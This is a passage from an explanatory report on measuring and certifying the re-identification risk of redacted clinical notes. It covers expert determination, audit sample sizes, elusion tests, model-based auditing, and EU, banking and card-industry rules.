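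It's debatable whether an expert may count the chance that someone tries to identify a patient. The regulation's test is whether a recipient "could" use the information to do so, and OCR refers to the recipient's "ability", which suggests that good intentions don't count. But OCR also allows an expert to require extra safeguards through a data use agreement, and a promise not to identify patients mainly affects whether people try. Scaiano and colleagues describe counting the chance of an attempt as common practice. They estimate it from a checklist of the recipient's security, contracts, motives and resources, so the estimate is subjective.

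A careful expert would report both figures, 3.2 and 64. The research release could reasonably qualify if the environment also limits what researchers can do, for example by blocking other data sets. The expert would find it hard to call the public release's risk very small, because an attacker could be expected to identify 144 patients and read their diagnoses.

### Estimating the risk from the story

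The "one in a thousand" is the weakest number in the example. With a table, an expert can count how many patients share the same age, sex and postcode. Ford and colleagues argue that this isn't possible with free text, because the number of revealing details varies between documents and is unknown until a person or program has read each document.

The formula from Scaiano and colleagues doesn't solve this problem. Their Michigan test covered details such as dates, towns and organisations, but not occupations, so "state poet laureate" would have added nothing to the estimated risk. They also acknowledge that a single quasi-identifier may be enough to identify a patient with a very rare disease.

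A better approach is to have people try to identify patients from a sample of the redacted letters. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (2020) describes the first such test on a clinical trial report, following methods from UK public bodies. It also notes that a tribunal judge had used the success of such a test as the main criterion for deciding whether information was personal. For a hospital's letters, the testers should have the same outside information as the anticipated recipient. A failed attempt is useful evidence, but a relative or colleague of the patient could still identify them.

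### Do existing thresholds suit text?

The best-known threshold for re-identification risk is 0.09, which is used in publishing clinical-trial documents. The European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) encourage drug companies to keep the risk at or below this level, in line with guidance from the agency and Health Canada. Companies must state their target and the risk before and after anonymisation, and attest that they have done the assessment properly.

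If at least eleven people share each combination of details, an attacker who finds the right group has at most a 1 in 11 chance (about 0.09) of picking the right person. Scaiano and colleagues report that other organisations have used minimum group sizes of 3, 5 or 20, which correspond to risks of 0.33, 0.2 and 0.05.

The 0.09 threshold doesn't suit missed names. Suppose 900 of 10,000 letters contain a patient's full name and the rest reveal nothing. The average risk is 0.09, but an attacker would know exactly who 900 of the patients were. Patients in groups of eleven similar people would face about the same average risk, but the attacker wouldn't know which guesses were right. The European Medicines Agency says companies must generally anonymise all direct identifiers, so the threshold applies to the remaining details, not to missed names.

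Even in clinical trials, few companies have calculated the risk. In the European Medicines Agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, 26 of 29 early submissions for medicines that were neither generics nor for rare diseases assessed the risk qualitatively, for example as "low", and only two used a number. Parexel, a consultancy, counted one quantitative assessment among the 11 procedures published in 2021. The agency now prefers numbers and expects companies to justify a qualitative assessment. According to its *Summary of changes to the External guidance* (2025), the report form is now mandatory.

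For direct identifiers in text, Scaiano and colleagues use a benchmark of 0.95 recall. They took the figure from *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran’s health administration clinical documents* (2012) and made it stricter by applying it to all-or-nothing recall. If every letter contains the patient's name, a redactor at this benchmark would still miss the name in about 500 of 10,000 letters. That may be tolerable inside a secure environment, but not on a public website.

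*Automated De-Identification, Consistent Obfuscation, and Regulatory Grade Validation*, a 2025 preprint about a commercial system used on two billion notes, describes a requirement of less than 5% "PHI prevalence". If this is a share of notes, up to 100 million of them could still contain PHI. The figure measures how much PHI remains, but the regulation's test is how likely it is that a recipient could identify someone. An expert would still need to work out what the remaining PHI is and who will read it.

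### Certifying a method instead of a data set

A hospital that writes new letters every day can't ask an expert to examine each batch. OCR's guidance on expiry dates refers to a determination about a data set "or the method that generated such a data set", which suggests that an expert can certify a process. The University of California, San Francisco, describes its pipeline as a certified process in *A certified de-identification system for all clinical text documents*.

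An expert's certificate comes with conditions. A consultancy's page, *HIPAA De-identification Expert*, says its final report determines that the risk is low as long as the client follows the recommended procedures. For a redactor, those procedures should specify the model version, operating point, note types, surrogate method and recipients. The consultancy also says it can start a project with only a description of the data fields. That may be enough to plan work on a table, but an expert has to read some redacted letters to judge them.

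The regulation doesn't require a certificate to have an expiry date. HHS says some experts set one because computing power and access to outside data change. When a certificate expires, the text already released may still be adequately protected, but an expert has to examine whether future releases need different treatment.

A change in the system can make the certificate out of date sooner:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What the expert needs |
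|---|---|---|
| New model version or fine-tuning | Recall in any category | A new test of every category |
| New note type or hospital | Recall and the risk from stories | A marked sample of the new notes |
| New recipient | Chances of an attempt, recognition and a match | A new risk estimate; the recall test can stay |
| Better attack on surrogates | Chance of recognition | A new risk estimate |
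| Second release about the same patients | Assumption that nobody can combine releases | A check of both releases together |

An update that improves average recall still needs a new test, because it can make the model worse at finding names, as fine-tuning did with AnonCAT. A certificate based on the old version would then seriously understate the risk to patients.

A change of recipient can matter just as much. If the hospital in the worked example moved its letters from the research environment to a public website, the redactor would make the same mistakes, but the expected number of identified patients would rise from 3.2 to 144.

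### Objections to relying on experts

Experts choose their own thresholds, and the organisation that wants to release the data usually pays the experts. They also have many measures to choose from. Ren, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *How do we measure privacy in text?*, reviewed 47 papers and found six notions of privacy. An expert under pressure could pick a measure that makes the release look safe. The research behind the methods also has commercial ties, since Scaiano and three co-authors had financial interests in a company that develops de-identification software.

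Defenders of letting a hospital pay the expert can point out that clients also pay financial auditors, and that the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) can examine the expert's qualifications and analysis. But OCR might not do so until after a leak. The hospital can reduce the conflict of interest by setting the measure and threshold before anyone sees the test results, and by paying the expert the same fee whether or not the text passes.

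Outsiders also rarely see the certificates. The hospital has to show its analysis to OCR on request, but not to patients or the public. *Beyond Accuracy* (2023) reports that organisations in several countries had certified a commercial redactor through independent expert determination, and John Snow Labs' *Delivering Regulatory-Grade Automated Multimodal Medical Data De-identification* advertises a separate certificate for each deployment. Separate certificates are better than one for the whole product, because the notes and recipients differ between deployments. But a buyer still needs to know which threshold the expert used, who the anticipated recipients were, and how many patients' names the redactor missed in the test.

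A hospital has reason to keep some of this private, because an attacker could learn from a full report which names the redactor tends to miss. It could still publish a short summary with the threshold, the estimated risk, the type of recipient and the expiry date, much like the form for clinical trials.

Finally, recall measured at one site may not hold at another, as happened with Stanford's small model. The Veterans Health Administration study behind the 0.95 benchmark warns that its findings don't necessarily apply to other organisations or types of document. Published comparisons are little help in choosing a figure to rely on because, as Burkin points out, few test different kinds of redactor on the same unseen notes with the same scoring method.

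The best reply to this objection is to test the redactor on the hospital's own notes, as Scaiano and colleagues did in Michigan. They also calculated a confidence interval for the risk and compared its upper end with the threshold, so testing on fewer notes made the redactor harder to approve. This is a sensible rule for any expert, but it requires people to mark enough notes to measure rare misses.

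## How large an audit is needed to support a claim about missed identifiers?

If reviewers read 299 randomly chosen documents after redaction and find no identifiers, a hospital can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its redacted documents still contain one. To claim fewer than 0.1%, it needs 2,995 documents in which reviewers find none. Both figures assume that reviewers never overlook an identifier and that a missed identifier in one document doesn't make one in another more likely. Neither assumption is usually true, so most audits need to be larger.

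### Marking the original or reading the output

A hospital can estimate recall by having people mark every identifier in a sample of original notes and counting how many the redactor finds. It can also estimate how many notes leak identifiers by having people read a sample of redacted notes and counting those that still contain one.

Marking is slower, but it shows which categories the redactor is bad at. Reading the output also tests the steps after the model, such as the code that inserts surrogates. It doesn't measure recall, because the readers don't count what the software removed. If 1 note in 100 contains a phone number and the redactor misses half of these numbers, only 0.5% of notes will leak one, so the redactor will look much better at phone numbers than it is.

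The share of identifiers missed and the share of notes still containing one can differ widely. *Lessons Learned from Deidentifying 700 Million Patient Notes* (Mico and Taiyab, 2022) describes an audit at Providence, a US hospital network that used a commercial redactor from John Snow Labs. People corrected the software's marks on 683 notes. The software had found 98% of the 4,537 identifiers, but 13% of the notes still contained at least one. Dates made up 83% of the identifiers, and the published breakdown implies that the software missed under 1% of dates but about 13% of patient names.

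The annotators at Providence could see the software's marks while they worked. This saves time but makes it easier to miss an identifier the software missed.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers who search a company's files for evidence use a check similar to reading redacted output, called an elusion test. After the search, they draw a random sample from the documents they plan neither to hand over nor to read, and count the relevant ones. According to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, lawyers often prefer this test when relevant documents are rare, because estimating recall directly would mean reading too many irrelevant ones.

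Even a low elusion rate can mean many missed documents. In a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, the court ordered Deal Genius to run an elusion test. The company sampled 2,397 of 590,706 leftover documents and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the full set of leftovers would contain about 490 relevant documents, nine times the 54 the company had produced ten days earlier. Because this estimate is based on only two relevant documents, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 1,800.

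O2COOL then proposed a narrower search of the same pile, which found 28 documents, all relevant. When O2COOL asked for another search, Deal Genius refused. Philip Favro, the court-appointed special master for such disputes, ordered Deal Genius to review the 50 documents that this search had found. In *ORDER ADDRESSING THE PARTIES' DISPUTE RE ELUSION TESTING AND ADDITIONAL SEARCH TERMS*, Favro explains that further searches can be worthwhile despite a low elusion rate if the pile is large and relevant documents are rare.

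Redacted notes often have the same problem, since a leak rate of 0.08% across a million notes means 800 leaked notes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* also warns that an elusion sample alone can make recall look too high, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. A hospital can do the equivalent by reading a sample of redacted notes and marking the identifiers in a smaller sample of original notes.

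### How many documents to read

Suppose a share *p* of redacted documents leak. The probability that a random sample of *n* documents contains no leak is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1%, this is 0.0495 for 299 documents. A redactor that leaks in 1% of documents or more would therefore pass such an audit less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. For any other limit, the hospital needs:

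*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, this is close to 3 ÷ *p*. So if all *n* documents are clean, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

If reviewers catch only a share *s* of leaking documents, they will see leaks at a rate of *s* × *p*, so the formula uses this rate in place of *p*. The table shows how many documents a hospital has to read without finding a leak.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Reviewers catch every leak | Reviewers catch 80% of leaks |
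|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% of documents leak | 59 | 74 |
| Fewer than 1% | 299 | 373 |
| Fewer than 0.5% | 598 | 748 |
| Fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |
| Fewer than 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 |

The same formula works for names or patients. The opening section's invented claim about LGH is that the redactor leaves at most 1 in 200 patient names in discharge letters. Supporting that claim requires an audit of about 600 names from different patients with no misses.

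The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the release unless the release is small. For a release of 1,000 letters, a sample of about 260 with no missed identifiers would support a claim of "fewer than 1%", while 299 are enough for ten thousand letters or a billion. But the number of leaking letters the claim allows grows with the release, from up to 100 in ten thousand to up to ten million in a billion. A hospital with a very large release therefore needs a stricter claim and a larger sample to support it.

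A sample of 299 is also a harsh test, because a single leak fails it. A redactor that leaks in 0.5% of documents meets the 1% limit comfortably, but it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean ones. A larger audit can allow some leaks and still support the same claim:

| Leaks found | Documents needed to support "fewer than 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A redactor that leaks in 0.1% of documents would pass the 299-document audit 74% of the time and the 773-document one 99% of the time.

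The hospital has to choose the sample size before the reading starts. If it finds one leak among 299 documents, then reads another 174 and finds no more, the second row of the table doesn't apply, because the redactor has had two chances to pass. The hospital's confidence is about 92% instead of 95%. If it fixes the redactor after a failed audit, it needs a fresh sample, because the fix may work only on the documents that prompted it.

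### Why a margin of error is the wrong target

Many audits instead choose their sample size from a margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises margin-of-error language and the phrase "statistically significant sample", and points out that a vendor who promises "±2% at a 95% confidence level" usually just means a random sample of 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces lawyers' "odd fixation" on a sample of 2,399 documents to the same calculation. Deal Genius read almost exactly that many documents.

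A margin of two percentage points is of little use when the rate is 0.08%, because the true rate could then be as high as 2.08%. The sample can support a tighter upper limit, such as 0.125% if all 2,399 documents are clean.

Mico and Taiyab calculated their sample size of 683 notes this way, using an expected proportion of 80% and a margin of error of three points. The sample was large enough to show that roughly 10% to 16% of notes leaked. It could not have supported a claim of a 0.1% leak rate, because even if all 683 notes had been clean, the upper limit on that rate would have been 0.44%.

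### When reviewers overlook leaks

*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) reports a figure close to the table's 80% for one reader of nursing notes. Two readers together did slightly worse than they would have if their misses had been independent, so they probably tended to miss some of the same identifiers.

Those readers read ordinary notes. If the redactor has inserted surrogates, an auditor has to spot one real name among many invented ones, and readers in an earlier experiment found only 27% of such leaks. At that rate, a hospital would need 1,109 clean documents to support "fewer than 1%". The auditors should therefore read a copy with placeholders or highlighted surrogates, even if researchers will get a version with unmarked surrogates.

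A hospital can estimate what share of leaks its reviewers catch by planting fake ones. Suppose it puts an invented name into each of 50 redacted letters, mixes the letters into the audit, and the reviewers catch 40 of the names. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but with only 50 planted leaks the true rate could be as low as 66%. Planning for 66% raises the sample from 373 to about 450. The planted leaks also have to resemble the redactor's real misses, because "Ruth Adeyemi" in the first line of a letter is much easier to catch than "TCH" in the middle of a paragraph.

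The hospital also has to define what counts as a leak before reviewers see the results, because otherwise they will be tempted to choose a definition that lets the model pass. In the Greek notes that Rorris and colleagues studied, the leak rate is 42% if any leftover identifier counts, 10% if the identifier must be connected to the patient, such as part of a home address, and 0.6% if it must be a complete detail, such as a relative's phone number.

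### Several notes from one patient

The formula treats each document as an independent test, but missed identifiers tend to recur across one patient's notes, so reading ten of Ruth Adeyemi's letters may show little more than reading one.

Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent documents a sample is worth:

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of notes per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between leaks in the same patient's notes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose an audit finds no leaks in 300 notes, ten from each of 30 patients. If *ρ* is 0, the upper limit on the leak rate is 1%. If *ρ* is 0.5, the notes are equivalent to about 55 independent ones and the limit is 5.3%. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to 30 and the limit is 9.5%.

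This is why Burkin got wide intervals from over a thousand nursing notes. The full set of 2,434 notes came from only 163 patients, and Burkin used some of those patients to develop the software and the rest to test it.

Taking one note from each patient avoids the problem but creates a smaller one, because a patient with eighty notes is then no more likely to appear than a patient with one. The sample therefore underrepresents notes from frequent patients unless the hospital gives them more weight. A hospital that mainly cares about how many patients it exposes can choose 299 patients at random and read everything it plans to release about them. If it finds no missed identifiers, it can claim that fewer than 1% of patients are exposed. With ten notes per patient, that means reading nearly 3,000 notes.

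Shared templates have the same effect as shared patients. In the Greek test, 22 notes kept a hospital's short brand name in the letterhead, and all of them came from two institutions. The auditors would have learned almost nothing new from reading more letters with those letterheads.

### Note types and patient groups

Suppose 90% of LGH's release is discharge letters and 10% is psychiatric letters. A random sample of 299 will contain about 30 psychiatric letters, and if none of those has a missed identifier, the hospital can claim only that fewer than about 10% of psychiatric letters have one. To support "fewer than 1%" for both types, it has to read 299 of each. Drawing a separate sample from each group is called stratified sampling.

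The results then need weighting by each letter type's share of the release to give an overall rate. If 5% of psychiatric letters leak and 0.5% of discharge letters do, the overall rate is 0.95%, because most of the release is discharge letters. Pooling the two equal samples would give 2.75%.

Patient groups need separate samples too, since redactors can miss far more names from some languages than from others. At Providence, Mico and Taiyab compared the share of notes with identifiers before and after redaction. By this measure, 17% of white patients' notes that had contained identifiers still did after redaction, compared with 33% for Asian patients. But the sample had only 42 notes from Asian patients, and Mico and Taiyab say they need a larger one to test the difference. If about three-quarters of those 42 notes contained identifiers, as in the sample as a whole, the true rate for Asian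 patients could be roughly 19% to 50%. Even if redaction had left no identifiers in any of the 42 notes, the upper limit on the rate would have been 6.9%.

A hospital that wants to compare patient groups in an audit has to plan for it before removing the details that define those groups. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* reports no such comparison because the team never extracted those details from the notes. A hospital can take them from its own patient database, use them to draw the audit samples, and keep them separate from the redacted text.

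An audit can also check whether its sample resembles the full collection. *PHI Labeling Metrics*, a page from Stanford, compares the two by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Patients aged 65 or over account for 37% of the labelled notes but 43% of all notes, so an unweighted average gives older patients slightly too little weight.

### Searching for rare, severe leaks

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare leaks. If 1 letter in 10,000 contains a patient's full name beside a psychiatric diagnosis, a release of a million letters would include a hundred such letters, but a random sample of 299 would have only a 3% chance of including one.

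It is better to look where such leaks are likely. *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020) describes a check in which staff draw 1,000 random notes from the 200 most common note types, pick 100 that are long or in which the software found many identifiers, and read those for leaks. For tables of observations, they take 80,000 rows, count how often each word appears, and read the 10,000 rarest words, because a surname the software missed is more likely to be among them than a common medical term.

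LGH could also search the redacted text for names in its patient database, unusual occupations such as "poet laureate", and cases that its press office knows about. Such searches can find many more problems than random reading, as they did in the patent dispute. But the hospital can't use them to estimate the leak rate for the whole release, because notes with many identifiers leak more often than average notes. It needs a random sample to estimate the rate and targeted searches to find the worst cases, and it should keep their results separate.

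### What published audits support

*Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* (Mochizuki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit at two Japanese cancer hospitals in which two auditors read 400 redacted narratives and found no apparent direct identifiers. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is about 0.75%, so roughly 290 of the study's 38,841 narratives could still contain such identifiers. If the auditors caught only 80% of leaks, the limit rises to 0.93%.

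Even that is somewhat optimistic. The auditors took narratives only from types of cancer with at least 50 verifiable cases, in proportion to the number of patients with each. The result therefore doesn't cover rarer cancers, whose patients may be easier to identify, and it could be inaccurate if patients with some cancers have many more notes than others. The paper doesn't report how many patients the 400 narratives came from. The two auditors had only about 30 documents in common, and since neither found a leak, their agreement doesn't show how many leaks either would miss.

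There is some reason to expect few leaks, because the software masks every character and then restores only approved words and the medical details that a model has recognised. It deliberately keeps calendar dates, so a clean audit doesn't mean the text would meet Safe Harbor. Mochizuki and colleagues call the audit a "sanity check" and acknowledge that identifiers could remain outside the sample.

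Counting missed names per report can add useful information to the overall percentage removed. In *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, Lukmanjaya, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based redactor that replaces names with labels such as "[FATHER]". In an Australian audit of 100 randomly chosen reports about children at risk, it removed 93% of the name mentions. But each report had about 74 mentions, so the redactor still missed 524, or about five per report.

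Lukmanjaya and colleagues also counted the reports affected by each cause of error. In 32 reports, the redactor missed names that weren't in the structured fields it relies on. It missed misspelled names in 16 reports and nicknames in 11. These counts can overlap, so at least 32 reports leaked a name. At that rate, about 3,200 of the project's 10,000 reports would leak a name. The counts also suggest that adding more names to the structured fields would help more than a spelling checker would.

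The same audit provides little evidence about rare categories. The redactor missed 6 of 17 mentions of early learning centres, so the true miss rate could be from 14% to 62%. None of the 100 reports mentioned a prison. One person, who had also developed the redactor, marked the identifiers in all the reports because access rules did not allow anyone else to read them, and nobody measured how many that person overlooked.

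The largest claim covers two billion notes at Providence. *Automated De-Identification, Consistent Obfuscation, and Regulatory Grade Validation* reports that the software obscured 99% of identifiers, and that a "red team" of mock attackers spent three months on 790 randomly selected patients without identifying any. Lead author Veysel Kocaman and co-author David Talby work for John Snow Labs, which sells the software. Co-author Lindsay Mico presented the 2022 audit for Providence.

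The red team's failure to identify any of 790 patients supports an upper limit of 0.38% on the re-identification rate, or about 3,800 patients per million. That limit applies only to attackers with the same skills and information as the red team, which the paper's abstract doesn't describe. John Snow Labs' *Medical Data De-identification* says that an outside security company did the testing, which makes it more credible. The page also lists a manual review of more than 35,000 notes. If those notes were a random sample from different patients and none contained a leak, they could support a leak rate below 1 in 11,000. But the page doesn't say how many leaks were found or how the notes were chosen, so the size of the review doesn't support any particular rate. John Snow Labs also sells expert determinations for pipelines like this one, which gives it a further interest in the result.

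The table compares what these audits support, assuming random samples, independent documents and reviewers who caught everything.

| Audit | Checked | Found | Supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki and colleagues | 400 redacted narratives | No direct identifiers | Fewer than 0.75% leak a direct identifier |
| Rorris and colleagues | 500 synthetic notes | 3 with a complete patient-linked detail | Fewer than about 1.5% leak one |
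| Mico and Taiyab | 683 notes | 13% with an identifier left | Fewer than about 16% leak |
| Lukmanjaya and colleagues | 100 reports | At least 32 with a name left | More than about 24% leak a name |
| *Automated De-Identification* | 790 patients | None identified | Fewer than 0.38% identifiable by the same team |

None of them comes close to supporting a leak rate of 0.1%.

### Using a second model as the auditor

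A second model can read every redacted document, which people can't do for a million notes. It can also detect things that people miss. In Texas, for example, models flagged local identifiers that the annotators had overlooked.

The leaks in redacted text are identifiers that one model has already missed, so a second model may be more likely to miss them too. The clinical tagger in Burkin's development tests, for example, found 87% of all identifiers but only about 70% of those that the language model had missed. A hospital that audited the language model with this tagger and assumed it would catch 87% of leaks would make its audit too small.

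Other language models may share even more blind spots. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, the four best models had a fifth of the misses in common, mostly ambiguous partial dates and local identifiers. The team also tested 14 set-ups with several steps or models, including one in which the same model searched its own output for leftover identifiers. None had a better F1 score than a single pass with a good prompt. A vote among several models raised recall from 0.981 to 0.986 on the ten re-marked notes, cutting misses by about a quarter, but it also removed more harmless text and cost six times as much to run.

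A model is likely to be a particularly weak auditor of a redactor that learned from it. Gemini, for instance, would probably miss many of the same names as Stanford's small model. Rorris and colleagues deliberately kept the redactor's list of hospitals out of their own final check because "a second opinion drawn from the same knowledge is not a second opinion". But the check was still ineffective despite its independence. It gave 2 warnings for 271 leftover identifiers, so staff who relied on it would have had almost no idea how much remained.

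The safest way to use a second model is to have it flag suspicious documents, then run an elusion test, in which people check a random sample of the documents it didn't flag. Suppose a hospital's model flags 600 of 10,000 redacted letters, and people check those and remove any leaks. If they then read a random 299 of the other 9,400 and find no leaks, the hospital can claim that fewer than 94 of the unflagged letters leak. This holds even if the model shares the redactor's blind spots, because the claim is based on people reading a random sample of the letters the model passed.

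The readers can also miss certain kinds of identifiers, as the Texas annotators did with operating-room codes such as "LT OR". A hospital should therefore give its readers a list of local abbreviations, buildings and room codes before they start, and include some of those terms among the planted leaks.

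## What do data protection, finance and court rules ask of the same tools?

Compliance with EU data protection law and the card industry's rules depends on the text that remains after redaction. In US litigation, lawyers who hand over a privileged document by mistake can often keep the privilege if they were careful. US bank regulators focus on how a bank tests and monitors its models. None of these regimes sets an acceptable miss rate, so an audit result that is valuable under one can be nearly useless under another.

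### Anonymous and pseudonymous text in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about an identified or identifiable person. It still covers pseudonymised text for anyone who can reverse it, but does not cover anonymous text. To decide whether a person is identifiable, an organisation has to consider the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, including the cost, the time required and the available technology.

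The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, explains this test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines are still a draft, and the public consultation ends on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

The chance of identification must be "insignificant" but need not be zero, and the EDPB gives no numerical threshold. A method of identification is excluded from the assessment if it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort, or is illegal and there is no evidence that people would break the law to use it. A promise in a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, which is hard to prove and may change.

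These limits would change the worked example of Expert Determination, HIPAA's risk-based method. In that example, assuming a 5% chance that anyone would try to identify patients reduced the expected number identified in a research environment from 64 to 3.2. If that 5% was based on the researchers' good intentions and a signed agreement, a European hospital should plan for a number closer to 64. It could still lower its estimate to account for technical controls, such as blocking researchers from bringing in other data.

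The EDPB proposes three checks for anonymity: no record is unique, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. A collection of medical letters will almost always fail the first check because hardly any two patients have the same history. The letters may still be anonymous, but the hospital has to work out whether someone could use a unique history to single out the patient.

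### EDPS v SRB

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, put Banco Popular into resolution, the EU's procedure for failing banks. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation, and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each carried a code that only the SRB could link to a name. The SRB hadn't told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. After five complaints about this, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found a breach.

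The case reached the EU's highest court, which made three findings, according to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025):

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, without further analysis.
- Pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone who receives it.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collecting organisation can identify, not on what the recipient can.

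In the second finding, the court sets two conditions for treating Deloitte's copy as anonymous, according to the judgment reproduced by Lexploria: Deloitte must be unable to undo the coding and unable to identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking. The court didn't decide that Deloitte met these conditions. It sent the case back to the lower court, according to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

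Redacted notes can therefore be personal data for a hospital but anonymous for an independent research institute. The EDPB applies the hospital's perspective to any company that processes the notes on the hospital's behalf, so notes that are personal data for the hospital are also personal data for that company. If redaction misses a name, the notes fail the second condition, because the institute can identify the patient without cross-checking anything.

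If opinions relate to their authors, as in the first finding, a doctor's assessment of Ruth Adeyemi is personal data about both of them. HIPAA's Safe Harbor list doesn't cover treating staff, so a redactor that misses doctors' names may satisfy it and still leave in the text what EU law treats as personal data.

### Can a measured miss rate fit the EU test?

It can help to show that leftover details are harmless, but it probably can't excuse leftover names.

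A miss rate is arguably acceptable because the test concerns likelihood. If a redactor leaves a name in 1 letter in 1,000, each patient's chance of exposure is 0.1% before anyone reads the letters, and a hospital might call that insignificant. The EDPB also gives an example in which someone infers the salaries of a company's staff, gets one right and can't tell which, and it doesn't treat that technique as effective. The attack on New York notes with a 0.34% success rate looks similar, because the attacker couldn't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones.

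A dataset that contains someone's name, however, is one of the EDPB's examples of data that is plainly not anonymous. The EDPB applies the likelihood test only to people whom nobody has identified yet, and it requires the risk of identification to be insignificant for every person in the dataset. Otherwise the hospital has to treat the whole dataset as personal data, unless it can find the exposed records and handle them separately.

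If redaction leaves a name in 1 letter in 1,000, a release of 10,000 letters would contain about ten names. To be 95% confident that a release of that size contains no names, reviewers would have to read 9,500 letters and find none, because a single letter with a name would have a 5% chance of being among the 500 they skip.

A hospital is usually better off treating the redacted text as personal data and the redactor as a safeguard. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, names pseudonymisation as one possible measure, and calls for regular testing of whether such measures work. A measured miss rate is good evidence of whether the redactor works. The hospital then shouldn't advertise the text as "anonymous" or "de-identified", terms the EDPB tells organisations to avoid while people remain identifiable.

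The UK kept the GDPR's definitions when it left the EU, but its courts don't have to follow EDPS v SRB. The ICO already took a similar view of pseudonymised data. Under its 2025 anonymisation guidance, the question is whether the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote". The ICO recommends imagining a motivated intruder, a competent person with no special knowledge who uses public sources to try to identify someone. A hospital can test its data by having someone attempt this. Like the EDPB's approach, the ICO's does not lower the estimated risk to reflect the chance that nobody tries.

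### Model risk guidance for US banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is not binding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and that it expects the guidance to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

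The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes fixed rules and generative AI, but covers other AI. If a bank installed Burkin's redactor, DeidSharp, the guidance would cover only part of it. The guidance excludes the patterns because they are rules, and the language model because it is generative. The clinical tagger probably counts as a model, because it calculates a probability for each label. This split makes little practical sense, and a bank should test the components together.

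For models in scope, the guidance describes several kinds of work:

| Practice | What it could mean for a redactor or message-screening model |
|---|---|
| Check that the design suits the purpose | Notice that the model has no label for something the bank must remove |
| Compare outputs with real outcomes | Have people read a random sample of messages the model did not flag |
| Monitor performance as conditions change | Retest when staff start using a new chat service |
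| Keep an inventory | Record each model's version, use, owner and known weaknesses |
| Validate vendors' models too | Test on the bank's own text, even if the vendor keeps its code secret |

Validation normally comes before first use. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning review by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made. Banks should consider whether several models depend on the same data or assumptions. This dependence would be a problem if one language model had both trained the redactor and audited it. Each bank sets its own performance limits, so whether a recall of 95% is acceptable depends on the limit the bank has set.

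On 4 November, the OCC announced a separate framework for its examiners that covers generative models in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's new term for AI in general. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, human oversight, privacy and independent challenge. The OCC suggests ranking a system by what could go wrong and how much it can do without a person, instead of by how advanced it is. A redactor that emails files straight to outsiders would therefore need stricter controls than one that suggests redactions to a clerk. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks.

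### A missed card number

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is much less flexible. Card companies and banks enforce these industry rules through contracts with businesses that handle cards. Under version 4.0.1, published in 2024, a business must make full card numbers unreadable wherever it stores them, for example by encrypting them or removing some of the digits. It can't keep the three- or four-digit security code after a payment is authorised, even in encrypted form, unless it issues cards and has a legitimate need to.

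If a customer types a card number into a support chat and the redactor misses it, the stored transcript breaks the rule, however good the redactor's recall is. The standard also requires the business to have a plan for when a card number turns up where it shouldn't be. The business must secure or delete the number, find out how it got there, and fix the cause. It must also check at least once a year where it holds card data, so a forgotten archive of transcripts is also a problem.

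Card numbers are easier to find than names because their last digit is a checksum. Software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of ten. Only about one in ten random strings of digits passes this test, so a bank can search every redacted transcript with few false alarms. The search will still miss a number that a customer spells out in words or splits between two messages.

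### Court filings and public records

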